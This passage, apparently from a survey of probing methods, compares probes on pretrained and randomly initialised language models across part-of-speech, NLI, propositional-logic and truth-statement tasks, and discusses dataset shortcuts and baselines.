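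Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. For a baseline $B$ and a representation $R$, they train one probe on the two vectors joined together and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. If log loss is the measure, the difference between the probes estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R),$$

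the usable information in $R$ beyond what the same class of probes can get from $B$. With unlimited probes, the joint input would make no difference when $R$ already determines $B$, as a contextual vector determines its word. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word from $R$, and then supplying $B$ matters.

They applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using the word embeddings as the baseline. These are some of the results, in bits per example:

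| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For part of speech, half of the second layer's apparent deficit disappears. The layer had lost some information that the word embeddings already supply, but less of the information that context adds. In the twelve-layer transformer RoBERTa, subtraction likewise suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the contextual part persists much deeper. The results for named entities and sentiment hardly changed.

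These experiments did not include a random network, but the method would allow one. If $B$ were the vector from a randomly initialised copy, the conditional score would measure what the pretrained vector adds to the untrained one. Conditional probing doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs, so Hewitt and colleagues see it as a complement to description length and suggest that researchers could combine the two.

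### How strong should the probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the search for a suitably limited probe. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average log loss. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so a researcher should use the best one available. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

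They also object to control tasks. Giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", while a linear probe made this error less often. They suspected that the hidden-layer probe was combining separate cues in a way that misrepresents the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe was more accurate overall, so a simpler one would create more false impressions than it prevented.

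Some of the same researchers soon took a middle position. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show that both extremes fail, because the strongest probe reveals facts about sentences rather than networks, and the simplest probes rank vectors that only identify the word above BERT's. They propose plotting the best accuracy achievable at each level of probe complexity and measuring the area under the curve. One of their measures of complexity is how well the probe can fit shuffled labels.

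They also recommend harder tasks. When the probe had to find the head of every word in an English sentence, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT scored slightly below fastText.

The length of the variational code depends on the prior over the probe's weights, so this measure is open to the same dispute. *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher could choose a prior that favours almost any probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, argue that every score based on a trained classifier has this weakness, and report accuracies that varied by as much as 8% between training runs of the same classifier. Their alternative groups examples with the same label into regions that don't overlap regions with other labels.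 If the number of regions equals the number of labels, a linear boundary can separate the training data.

### Shortcuts in the edge-probing data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute the high scores of random networks to the datasets. They took 17 edge-probing datasets, covering part of speech and other tasks, and removed the test items that a probe can look up in its training data. They again compared BERT with a fully random copy. The results below are for a probe with one hidden layer. The first column gives the share of removable items, and the other two give BERT's lead in percentage points. The leads on the full test sets are calculated from the percentage drops in the paper.

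| Task | Items solvable by lookup | Lead on all items | Lead after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 17 | 55 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 30 | 46 |
| Dependencies | 38% | 28 | 38 |
| Constituents | 45% | 19 | 22 |
| Semantic roles | 32% | 25 | 29 |
| Relations | 3% | 39 | 39 |
| Whether two words are linked | 42% | 7 | 7 |

Removing the shortcuts widened the pretrained network's lead most for part of speech and entities, where the random network's accuracy had depended heavily on them. On entities, the random network's accuracy fell from about 60% to 39%, while BERT's fell from 89% to 85%. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained ones. But removing the shortcuts made little difference for relations or for deciding whether two words are grammatically linked. On a difficult pronoun dataset, a linear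 probe still scored about 50% on both networks after filtering, which is chance for two balanced answers.

These results don't fully explain why Voita and Titov found such small gaps in accuracy, because BERT's lead was already large on most of the unfiltered datasets. On relations, BERT scored about 66% and its random copy 26%, whereas ELMo's first layer scored 75.2% and its random copy 69.1%. The most likely reason for ELMo's smaller gap is that its random copy kept the trained word embeddings and BERT's did not, although the architectures and probes also differed. The choice of random network may therefore matter more than the shortcuts.

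Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is needed for large datasets. For a simple probe with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, the probe adds approximately $\frac{p}{2}\log n$ to the code length. This term is the same for a pretrained and a random network of equal width, so any difference in code length would come from how well the probe fits the labels. This is consistent with the code lengths for ELMo and its random copy, which closely follow the error rates. But the approximation assumes that different parameters give different predictions, which is not true of a probe with a hidden layer, because swapping two hidden units leaves every prediction unchanged. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's criticism is mainly about large datasets, so it applies less to relations, where the probe has only about 8,000 training examples.

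## Natural language inference on top of pretrained and random encoders

Word-level tests clearly favour pretrained networks when the probe has few labels or is scored by the number of bits needed to encode the labels. On NLI, the most thorough comparison of frozen encoders found almost no difference between pretrained and random ones. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent encoders of the same design on many tasks, froze each encoder, and trained new models on top of it for the nine tasks in GLUE, a language understanding benchmark. The baseline was an encoder of the same design with random weights.

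Three of the nine tasks matter most here. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs and three labels. RTE, drawn from a series of entailment competitions, has 2,500 training pairs and two labels. CoLA contains single sentences labelled as acceptable English or not. Its score is the correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100, so guessing scores about zero.

| Frozen encoder | MultiNLI | RTE | CoLA |
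|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 |
| Language model, 30 million news sentences | 74.2 | 57.4 | 30.7 |
| Language model, 4 million Wikipedia sentences | 74.0 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Trained to predict the next sentence | 73.3 | 63.9 | 16.0 |
| Trained on MultiNLI labels | 74.8 | 58.8 | 16.7 |

Pretraining on language modelling nearly doubled the CoLA score but added at most 0.3 points on MultiNLI. With roughly 10,000 development pairs, each MultiNLI score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

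The last row of the table shows that even an encoder trained on MultiNLI's own labels beat the random one by only 0.9 points. Scores in this set-up hardly depend on the quality of the encoder, so they couldn't have shown a large benefit from language modelling even if there were one.

The RTE scores are noisier because they come from only 277 development pairs. The news language model beat the random encoder by one pair, and the next-sentence encoder beat it by 19. That larger lead would fit the theory that sentence order carries evidence about entailment, but the same encoder scored below the random one on MultiNLI. Across all the encoders that Wang and colleagues pretrained, scores on MultiNLI and RTE correlated at only 0.14, although both tasks are about entailment. On RTE's separate test set, the news language model scored 51.3%, barely above chance.

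Wang and colleagues also applied their MultiNLI classifiers to about 1,000 pairs that experts wrote to isolate particular skills. The score is again a correlation, and people score roughly 80. On the pairs that test logic, the random encoder scored 12.5 and the news language model 9.1. The language model also scored slightly lower than the random encoder on world knowledge, word meaning and sentence structure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because either the encoders don't extract features suitable for robust reasoning, or the MultiNLI data and the model on top can't make use of them.

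### A task model that does much of the work

A linear probe on this encoder would have little capacity of its own, but the model that Wang and colleagues trained on top of it for MultiNLI was close to a complete NLI system. Three parts of the design helped the random encoder.

Every encoder took ELMo's spelling-based word vectors as input. Wang and colleagues kept the trained weights that produce these vectors in all the encoders, including the random one, to avoid trouble with unknown words. Their baseline therefore includes whatever ELMo learned about individual words from language modelling, and the comparison measures only what pretraining added to the recurrent layers above.

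A skip connection passed these word vectors straight to the task model, alongside the encoder's output. If the random layers scrambled useful information, the task model could still get it from the word vectors. Wang and colleagues say this makes the baseline especially strong.

The third part was an attention layer that compared every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis. Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, used nearly the same system and describe the comparison as a dot product. In its basic form, for premise vectors $a_i$ and hypothesis vectors $b_j$, the layer computes

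$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_i \cdot b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_i \cdot b_k)}, \qquad \tilde{a}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, b_j.$$

The new vector $\tilde{a}_i$ is an average of the hypothesis words, weighted by how well they match premise word $i$. Suppose the premise contains "dogs", the hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", and the dot products of its words with "dogs" are 0, 0, 3 and 1. The weights are then about 0.04, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.11, so the layer mostly pairs "dogs" with "animals". Trained word vectors make this pairing easy because they already place the two words near each other. Another recurrent network, trained on the MultiNLI labels, then processed the aligned vectors before the final classifier.

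A model that aligns words can score highly without any sentence encoder. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) retrained the Decomposable Attention Model, which aligns the word vectors of the two sentences and ignores word order. It reached 72.0% on MultiNLI, only about two points from the score of a system with a random encoder, though the two systems differ in other ways.

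Attention can't be the whole explanation for the news language model's small lead, because the lead was just as small on RTE, where Wang and colleagues left attention out after early results suggested that it hurt. They didn't remove the three components one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Kim and colleagues found the same contrast between grammar and inference. They wrote nine tests of function words, such as "not", "below" and "but". Four involve judging whether a sentence is natural, and the language-model encoder beat the random one on all four, by 10 to 20 points. The other five involve assigning NLI labels. Of these, the language-model encoder led only on comparatives such as "more" and "less", with 55% against 48%. It matched the random encoder or trailed it by up to 2 points on negation, quantifiers, prepositions and spatial expressions. Scores varied by about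 1 point between random initialisations.

The two groups of tests used different classifiers, so their results do not establish that language modelling teaches grammar but not inference. For the naturalness tests, Kim and colleagues trained a small network on about 400 examples per test. For the NLI tests, they used an attention model trained on all of MultiNLI. The part-of-speech experiments had already shown that a small classifier with little data depends much more on the encoder, so the choice of classifier could account for part of the contrast.

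### Labels that leak from the hypothesis

A classifier can also do well on NLI data without inferring anything. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly, whereas always giving the most common label scores about 35% on each.

The clues come from how crowd workers write hypotheses to fit an assigned label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" suggest contradiction, as does "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Generalising a caption gives an entailment, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a detail and tend to be longer. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. The annotator instructions may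 have encouraged some of these habits, since their example about two dogs gives "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried a stronger classifier, a recurrent network, on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI (69.0%) and MultiNLI (55.5%). On an existing dataset generated from semantic role annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result from models that used both sentences.

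On SICK, the classifier did no better than always predicting the most common label. The random encoders that scored above 80% on SICK must therefore have helped the probe compare the two sentences. This fits the explanation that most of the useful information in SICK comes from the words the two sentences share.

Word overlap is a second shortcut. A classifier needs both sentences to use it, but very little understanding of them. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, predicting entailment for these hypotheses is correct about 96% of the time. They make up only about 3% of all pairs, but a classifier can also learn from partial overlap.

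Both shortcuts require little more than the identity of the words, which a random encoder preserves well. The MultiNLI results can be ordered by how much information each model can use. They come from different experiments and a mix of development and test sets, so differences of about a point mean little.

| What the classifier has | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the frequency of each label | 35.5 |
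| The hypothesis alone | 55.5 |
| The sum of the word vectors in each sentence | 64.8 |
| Aligned word vectors, no encoder | 72.0 |
| Random encoder, skip connection and attention | 73.9 |
| Language-model encoder, skip connection and attention | 74.2 |

A classifier given only the hypothesis achieves about half of the random encoder's improvement over always guessing the most common label. Aligning the words of the premise and hypothesis achieves nearly all of it, so the recurrent layers, pretrained or not, add little. Higher accuracy is possible on MultiNLI, since BERT scored 83.5% when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for the task. But fine-tuning changes the representations, so this result isn't evidence of what a probe could extract from BERT before fine-tuning.

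Newer data has the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracy for hypothesis-only classifiers on NLI data generated by three large language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data also did much better on the other models' data than on SNLI, so the models' data may share patterns that are less common in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI.

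### What a test of inference has to rule out

Shortcuts raise the random baseline, and they can also create a gap between pretrained and random networks that has nothing to do with inference. A language model learns to give "nobody", "never" and "nothing" similar vectors, so a probe needs fewer examples to link them all to contradiction than it would on a fully random network. The pretrained network would then score higher on NLI because it makes negation in the hypothesis easier to detect.

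The simplest check is to run the hypothesis-only probe on both networks. For example, a pretrained network might lead a random one by 10 points when the probe has both sentences and by 8 points when it has only the hypothesis. Most of the lead could then come from the hypothesis alone, and reporting only the 10-point lead would overstate the evidence for inference.

Data in which the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the label are better. Kim and colleagues include two pairs that share the hypothesis "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing," which follows from "This is a common problem" but not from "This is not a common problem." A hypothesis-only classifier must give both pairs the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The overlap between premise and hypothesis is also nearly the same in both pairs. The label depends on how "not" in the premise combines with the two negations in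 the hypothesis, which is the exclusive-or problem that a linear probe on separate sentence vectors can't solve.

WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, often repeats a hypothesis from the training set in the development set with a different premise and the opposite label, so a classifier that memorises hypotheses does worse than chance. The random encoder scored 31.0% and the news language model 47.9%, both below the 56.3% from always giving the most common label. WNLI has only 634 training examples, so these scores don't prove that the encoders lacked the information. Still, removing a shortcut can leave no valid score to compare.

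Filtering an existing dataset is easier than writing a new one but less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI systems scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so the NLI system was evidently using the premise for many of them. But the hard pairs can have clues of their own. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore prefer balancing the clues across labels to deleting the easy pairs.

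A probe on an untrained encoder can also score well when its test pairs reuse items from its training set. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on language models at step 0 scored 0.86 to 0.89 on comparisons between numbers, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in training, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its arbitrary vector and then compare the values. An NLI probe could similarly learn that "animal" is usually entailed and "poodle" usually isn't. To prevent this, a researcher has to keep the test words, not just the test pairs, out of the probe's training set.

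Finally, the test must separate the encoder's contribution from the task model's by running the same task model on the random encoder and directly on the word embeddings. If the pretrained encoder beat both on balanced pairs with new words, that would be good evidence that pretraining had made information about the relation between the sentences easier to extract. Wang and colleagues found almost no lead for pretraining on MultiNLI, but their results don't meet this standard, so they don't settle whether pretraining has this effect.

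### The share that belongs to the word embeddings

Wang and colleagues gave both encoders trained word vectors, so their comparison can't show how much those vectors help. Cases, Luong and Potts (2017), in *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, varied only the vectors. They trained an LSTM with attention on SNLI, starting from either random or GloVe embeddings, and tuned the settings separately for each. Accuracy was about 76% with random embeddings and between 81% and 82% with GloVe.

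The whole network learned from about 550,000 labelled pairs, so this was not a probing experiment. But it suggests that trained embeddings can add 5 or 6 points on NLI even with plentiful labelled data. On SICK, by comparison, Wieting and Kiela's random encoders lost only 1.4 points without GloVe. A random encoder that keeps trained embeddings therefore already benefits from pretraining, perhaps by more than the layers above could add.

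GloVe embeddings made little difference when Cases and colleagues trained the network to classify pairs of single words, for example as a general term and a more specific one. The network scored 94.3% with random embeddings and 94.5% with GloVe. Adjusting GloVe to bring together words that are linked in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, raised the word-pair score to 95.7% but lowered accuracy on SNLI. An NLI model needs to know more than that dogs are animals, because negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "not an animal" entails "not a dog".

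In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used probes to examine what word embeddings contribute. They trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI, froze them, and probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. Researchers had often taken a high score on such probes as a sign that NLI training taught the model these properties. But if a model starts with GloVe embeddings, the information could also come from GloVe's pretraining, so Ravichander and colleagues trained a second set of models from random embeddings. NLI training updated the embeddings in both sets.

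The table gives the probe's accuracy with GloVe first and random initial embeddings second. Guessing scores 50%.

| Encoder trained on MultiNLI | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 83.7 / 60.1 | 76.9 / 67.0 | 75.4 / 64.7 |
| LSTM, average of states | 82.5 / 61.4 | 76.5 / 67.7 | 72.3 / 63.9 |
| LSTM, maximum of states | 78.3 / 62.9 | 74.0 / 69.5 | 68.5 / 62.8 |
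| LSTM, last state | 74.6 / 63.0 | 71.8 / 67.5 | 69.3 / 61.3 |

Without GloVe, the tense probe on the sum of word vectors lost about 70% of its improvement over guessing. The drop was smaller for the LSTMs and for the two number tasks, but it occurred in every case. Most of what the tense probe found in these NLI models came from GloVe's training to predict which words occur together, which took place before NLI training.

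Ravichander and colleagues then tested whether the model needed the property. They selected the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict a label. They trained a comparison model on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The tense probe scored 82.2% on the sum-of-words encoder trained only on the past tense and 82.4% on the one trained on mixed tenses. With random initial embeddings, the scores were again almost equal, at about 61%.

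They found the same effect in artificial data, where one string of letters "entailed" another if both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They also inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the encoder was small.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that models encode properties incidentally and that a probe can't show which information a model relies on. The evidence supports the second claim well, but the comparison behind the first lacks an untrained encoder. Zhang and Bowman's experiments showed that an LSTM with random weights preserves a good deal of information about the words it has processed, so the trained LSTM might only have failed to erase the "c". A random baseline would have shown how much of the incidental information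 NLI training added.

### Probing for the ingredients of logical inference

Researchers can probe for information that would help derive an NLI label, rather than for the label itself. In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen and Gao (2021) studied several symbolic systems, which solve NLI with explicit rules, and built seven probing tasks from the information these systems need. They ran linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on frozen BERT, RoBERTa and the related model DeBERTa.

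One task is lexical alignment. Given "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an instrument", the probe must match "instrument" to "saxophone" and not to "man". Another is to find the words that make two sentences contradict each other. A third is monotonicity, which determines how one can replace a word without making a true sentence false. In "Some dogs barked", one can replace "dogs" with the more general "animals", but in "No dogs barked", one can only replace it with a more specific word such as "poodles". The probe must label every word as allowing more general replacements, more specific ones, or neither.

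Chen and Gao estimated how much more information the hidden-layer probe could obtain from each model than from the best of four sets of word embeddings. The gain averaged 59% to 65% across the seven tasks, depending on the model. It was largest for lexical alignment, at 114% to 116%. On that task, the hidden-layer probe reached 87% to 91% accuracy with the models, while the best word embeddings scored 60.6%.

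The advantage in accuracy is real, but the figure of "over 100% more information" partly reflects a poorly fitted baseline. The label for lexical alignment is either "aligned" or "unaligned", so no representation can reveal more than 1 bit about it (0.69 in natural-logarithm units). Yet the listed gains are 1.14 to 1.16 before conversion to percentages. The gain is the baseline probe's log loss minus the loss of the probe on the language model. Since a loss can't be negative, the baseline probe must have done worse than if it had ignored the embeddings and predicted how common each label is. This can easily happen when a flexible probe overfits a training set of only 1,000 sentences.

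The results for monotonicity have a similar problem. The listed gain is 55% to 63%, but the hidden-layer probe's accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 65.7%, and the best word embeddings scored 51.9%. DeBERTa had the highest accuracy and the smallest gain. Chen and Gao rely on accuracy here and conclude that the models encode little about monotonicity. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI raised accuracy by only about 3 points in four of the five models, compared with 10 to 28 points on two tasks that involved aligning longer phrases. MultiNLI may contain too few examples that depend on monotonicity.

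All these gains are relative to word embeddings, and Chen and Gao didn't test a randomly initialised network. One of their baselines used random word vectors, but it had no layers to mix in context. Context matters for a task like monotonicity, because a vector for "dogs" alone can't show whether the word came after "some" or "no". An untrained transformer could retain some information about the earlier word, just as random layers over ELMo's embeddings improved most edge-probing scores. The gains therefore combine what the models learned with what their architecture would have supplied anyway, and separating the two would require testing a randomly initialised copy of each model.

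### The missing test on large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed a frozen large language model for NLI labels and run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy, though recent work comes close in several ways.

The closest experiment with pairs of texts is in *END* (2025), which uses a linear probe to judge whether a piece of context is useful for answering a question. The probe did substantially worse on a control model with random layers and the pretrained model's embeddings than on the pretrained model itself. Both models had the same embeddings, so the gap must come from the layers above them. The language model also processed the two texts together and could compare them itself, unlike the encoders of Wang and colleagues. Judging usefulness is a different task from judging entailment, though, and a passage that shares rare words with a question is likely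 to be useful.

Other recent controls involve single sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with a randomly initialised version at distinguishing true statements from false ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses models with random transformer layers as the baseline for semantic roles, but trains their word embeddings on the task. For lexical inference, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) finds that information about relations between concepts is spread across the middle layers.

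Merrill, Wu and colleagues have used Pythia's checkpoints, which go back to step 0, to track the entailment score in the output probabilities. Training a linear probe on the hidden vectors at the same checkpoints would directly test whether entailment also becomes easier to extract from the representations. For this test, the model would process each premise and hypothesis as one text, and each hypothesis would appear under different labels.

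## Logical equivalence and truth, where random networks score at chance

Random encoders score well on NLI partly because shared words and giveaway words such as "nobody" help to predict the label. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, pretrained networks on a language that offers almost no such clues. Its sentences are formulas of propositional logic, which combine true ($T$) and false ($F$) using "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$). To find the value of a formula, one works outwards from the innermost brackets:

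$$(((\neg T) \lor F) \lor (\neg T)) \;\to\; ((F \lor F) \lor F) \;\to\; (F \lor F) \;\to\; F.$$

"Not true" is false, and "or" gives false when both of its sides are false, so the whole formula is false.

Each pretraining string joined two formulas of equal value with an equals sign, as in $(T \land F) = (F \lor F)$, where both sides are false. No string equated a formula with a bare $T$ or $F$, so the pretraining data never gave a formula's value directly. Wu and colleagues generated about 819 million strings from formulas averaging about 49 symbols. They trained two transformers of about 87 million parameters each. One followed GPT-2, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it, and the other followed RoBERTa, which predicts hidden symbols from the text on both sides.

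### Probing for equivalence

They then froze each network, ran pairs of formulas through it one formula at a time, and trained a probe to judge whether the two had the same value. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, so a linear probe on the two vectors side by side would fail. They used a bilinear probe, which multiplies coordinates of one vector by coordinates of the other:

$$z = h_a^\top M h_b.$$

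Suppose the vectors' component along some direction is $+1$ for true formulas and $-1$ for false ones. Then some $M$ makes $z$ the product of the two formulas' components, which is positive exactly when the formulas have the same truth value. The probe was trained on a million pairs and tested on 10,000 pairs containing only formulas not seen in training.

The simple version of the probe receives one vector per formula, taken from the last symbol in the GPT-2-style network and averaged over all symbols in the RoBERTa-style one. A second version, the attention probe, also learns how much weight to give each symbol's vector. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks without a probe. They followed a formula with an equals sign and an incomplete formula such as $(T \land \_)$, and checked whether the network gave $T$ or $F$ the higher probability in the gap. The table gives accuracy in percent.

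| Test | GPT-2 style, random | GPT-2 style, pretrained | RoBERTa style, random | RoBERTa style, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 49.9 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Attention probe | 49.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| No probe | 50.0 | 97.0 | 50.0 | 95.4 |

The random baseline scores at chance throughout, and the GPT-2-style network scores about 49 points higher even with the simple probe. None of the NLI comparisons produced a gap close to this size.

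The RoBERTa-style network had no lead under the simple probe, although it could fill in the right value 95.4% of the time. If the probe could find each formula's value with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would judge 91% of pairs correctly (both values right, or both wrong). The network may work out the value only when there is a gap to fill, whereas the probe gets vectors from a formula processed alone. Or the value may be present in a form that the simple probe can't use. Adding layers to the attention probe raised its accuracy to as much as 83.4%, with the random network still at chance, which supports the second explanation. Either way, a pretrained network can score no better than a random one on a probe and still have learned the task.

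### Is the probe doing the logic?

The random networks show whether the attention probe, with its extra weights and million training examples, learned to evaluate formulas by itself. With the same training data, it scored 49.9% and 50.0% on them, so it can't solve the task from the symbols as a random network encodes them. Its perfect score on the pretrained GPT-2-style network must depend on something that pretraining added to the vectors.

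The chance score on random weights rules out only that the probe did all the computation. A pretrained network might still compute the values of a formula's parts, with the probe computing the last step. The RoBERTa-style results look rather like this, since accuracy rose from 50.1% to 63.8% and then 83.4% as the probe became more powerful.

Judging pairs also makes weak information about single formulas harder to detect. A probe that predicted a single formula's value with 55% accuracy would be right on only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ of pairs, which is hard to tell from chance with 10,000 test pairs. Wu and colleagues did not train a probe on the values of single formulas, so a random network could still encode them weakly.

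### What the training strings had to contain

Pretraining on equations alone was not enough. For every string $a=b$, Wu and colleagues had also included the reversed string $b=a$ and the repetitions $a=a$ and $b=b$. They tested what happened to the GPT-2-style network without them:

| Pretraining strings | Simple probe |
|---|---|
| $a=b$ only | 50.5 |
| With reversals | 50.3 |
| With repetitions | 92.7 |
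| With both | 98.8 |

A network trained on hundreds of millions of correct equations can therefore look just like an untrained one. The researchers suggest that the extra strings make the meaning of the equals sign easier to learn. Without those strings, learning it certainly does little to improve the network's predictions. Two formulas with the same value, otherwise chosen independently, share only that value, so working out the value of the first can save the network at most one bit in predicting the dozens of symbols in the second.

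Ordinary text doesn't systematically contain such repetitions. Wu and colleagues note that a corpus with the sentence "Corgis are the cutest dogs" is not guaranteed to include "Corgis are Corgis". But their result for $a=b$ alone may understate what the model learned, because they report it only for the simple probe, which also failed to detect what the RoBERTa-style network had learned.

### Strong transparency

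The experiment grew out of a theoretical reply to Bender and Koller's example of a model trained only on Java code. Bender and Koller had noted a possible exception, which is that programmers write tests asserting what code should produce, such as "assert x == 3" after "x = 3", and these assertions give indirect evidence of meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could get from such evidence if it could find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

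The answer depends on whether the language is strongly transparent, meaning that every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In ordinary arithmetic, "2+6" is 8 wherever it appears. Python is not strongly transparent, because the value of "x+6" depends on what the program has assigned to x.

For strongly transparent languages, assertions are enough to learn which expressions have the same value. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. The search must end, because the expression equals itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their recorded positions are equal, so a second procedure can compare them without further queries. In the formula language, every true formula would get one number and every false formula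 another. Merrill and colleagues extend the result to other relations between expressions, which would include entailment.

Without transparency, the method can fail. Their counterexample is a program with a function that checks whether a number $n$ is smaller than a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. The learner has to represent the function well enough to tell when its output equals "True". If the output is "True" for every $n$ up to 1,000, $M$ could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and the outputs in these two cases differ only once $n$ reaches 1,001. No matter how many values of $n$ return "True", some finite $M$ fits the answers as well as infinity does.

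This proves that learning from assertions is impossible for one specially constructed class of languages, and the proof relies on $n$ having no upper limit. If $n$ had a known maximum, the learner could repeatedly halve the range to find where the output changes. Merrill and colleagues make no firm claim about natural language.

Wu and colleagues follow the same two stages, pretraining the network on equations and then having a probe compare the network's frozen vectors. To test the role of transparency, they kept the form of the language but changed its meaning. Under the new rule, $(\neg T)$ changes every $T$ to $F$ in the part of the formula it is joined to, and $(\neg F)$ likewise changes every $F$ to $T$. In the formula at the start of this section, the final $(\neg T)$ now makes the first $T$ false, so the formula becomes true.

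The simple probe's accuracy on the GPT-2-style network fell from 98.8% to 79.9%, while the random network stayed at 50.0%. A probe that compared two independent readings would score 79.9% if each reading were about 89% accurate, so the fall is less steep than it looks. Without a probe, the GPT-2-style network filled in the right value 91.1% of the time. The RoBERTa-style network scored at chance on every test, including the one without a probe.

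Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency matters, but the new rule also makes formulas harder to evaluate. The probe compares complete formulas, whose values still depend only on their own symbols. The network's poor results might therefore come from the extra evaluation steps rather than from context dependence itself.

### True and false statements in English

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* includes a similar check on a large language model. Earlier work had found that a linear probe can often tell whether a statement is true from a model's vectors, and the researchers wanted to know whether the probe was creating this "truth direction" itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, took its vectors at layer 12 for a set of statements about classes of animals, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements. On the remaining 30%, the probes' ROC-AUC was as follows,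 where guessing scores 0.5:

| Probe | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* concludes that pretraining produces the truth direction, which seems right for the statements tested. But the check covers only layer 12 and one dataset. The researchers chose that layer because the pretrained model separated true from false statements best there, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best layer of a random network too.

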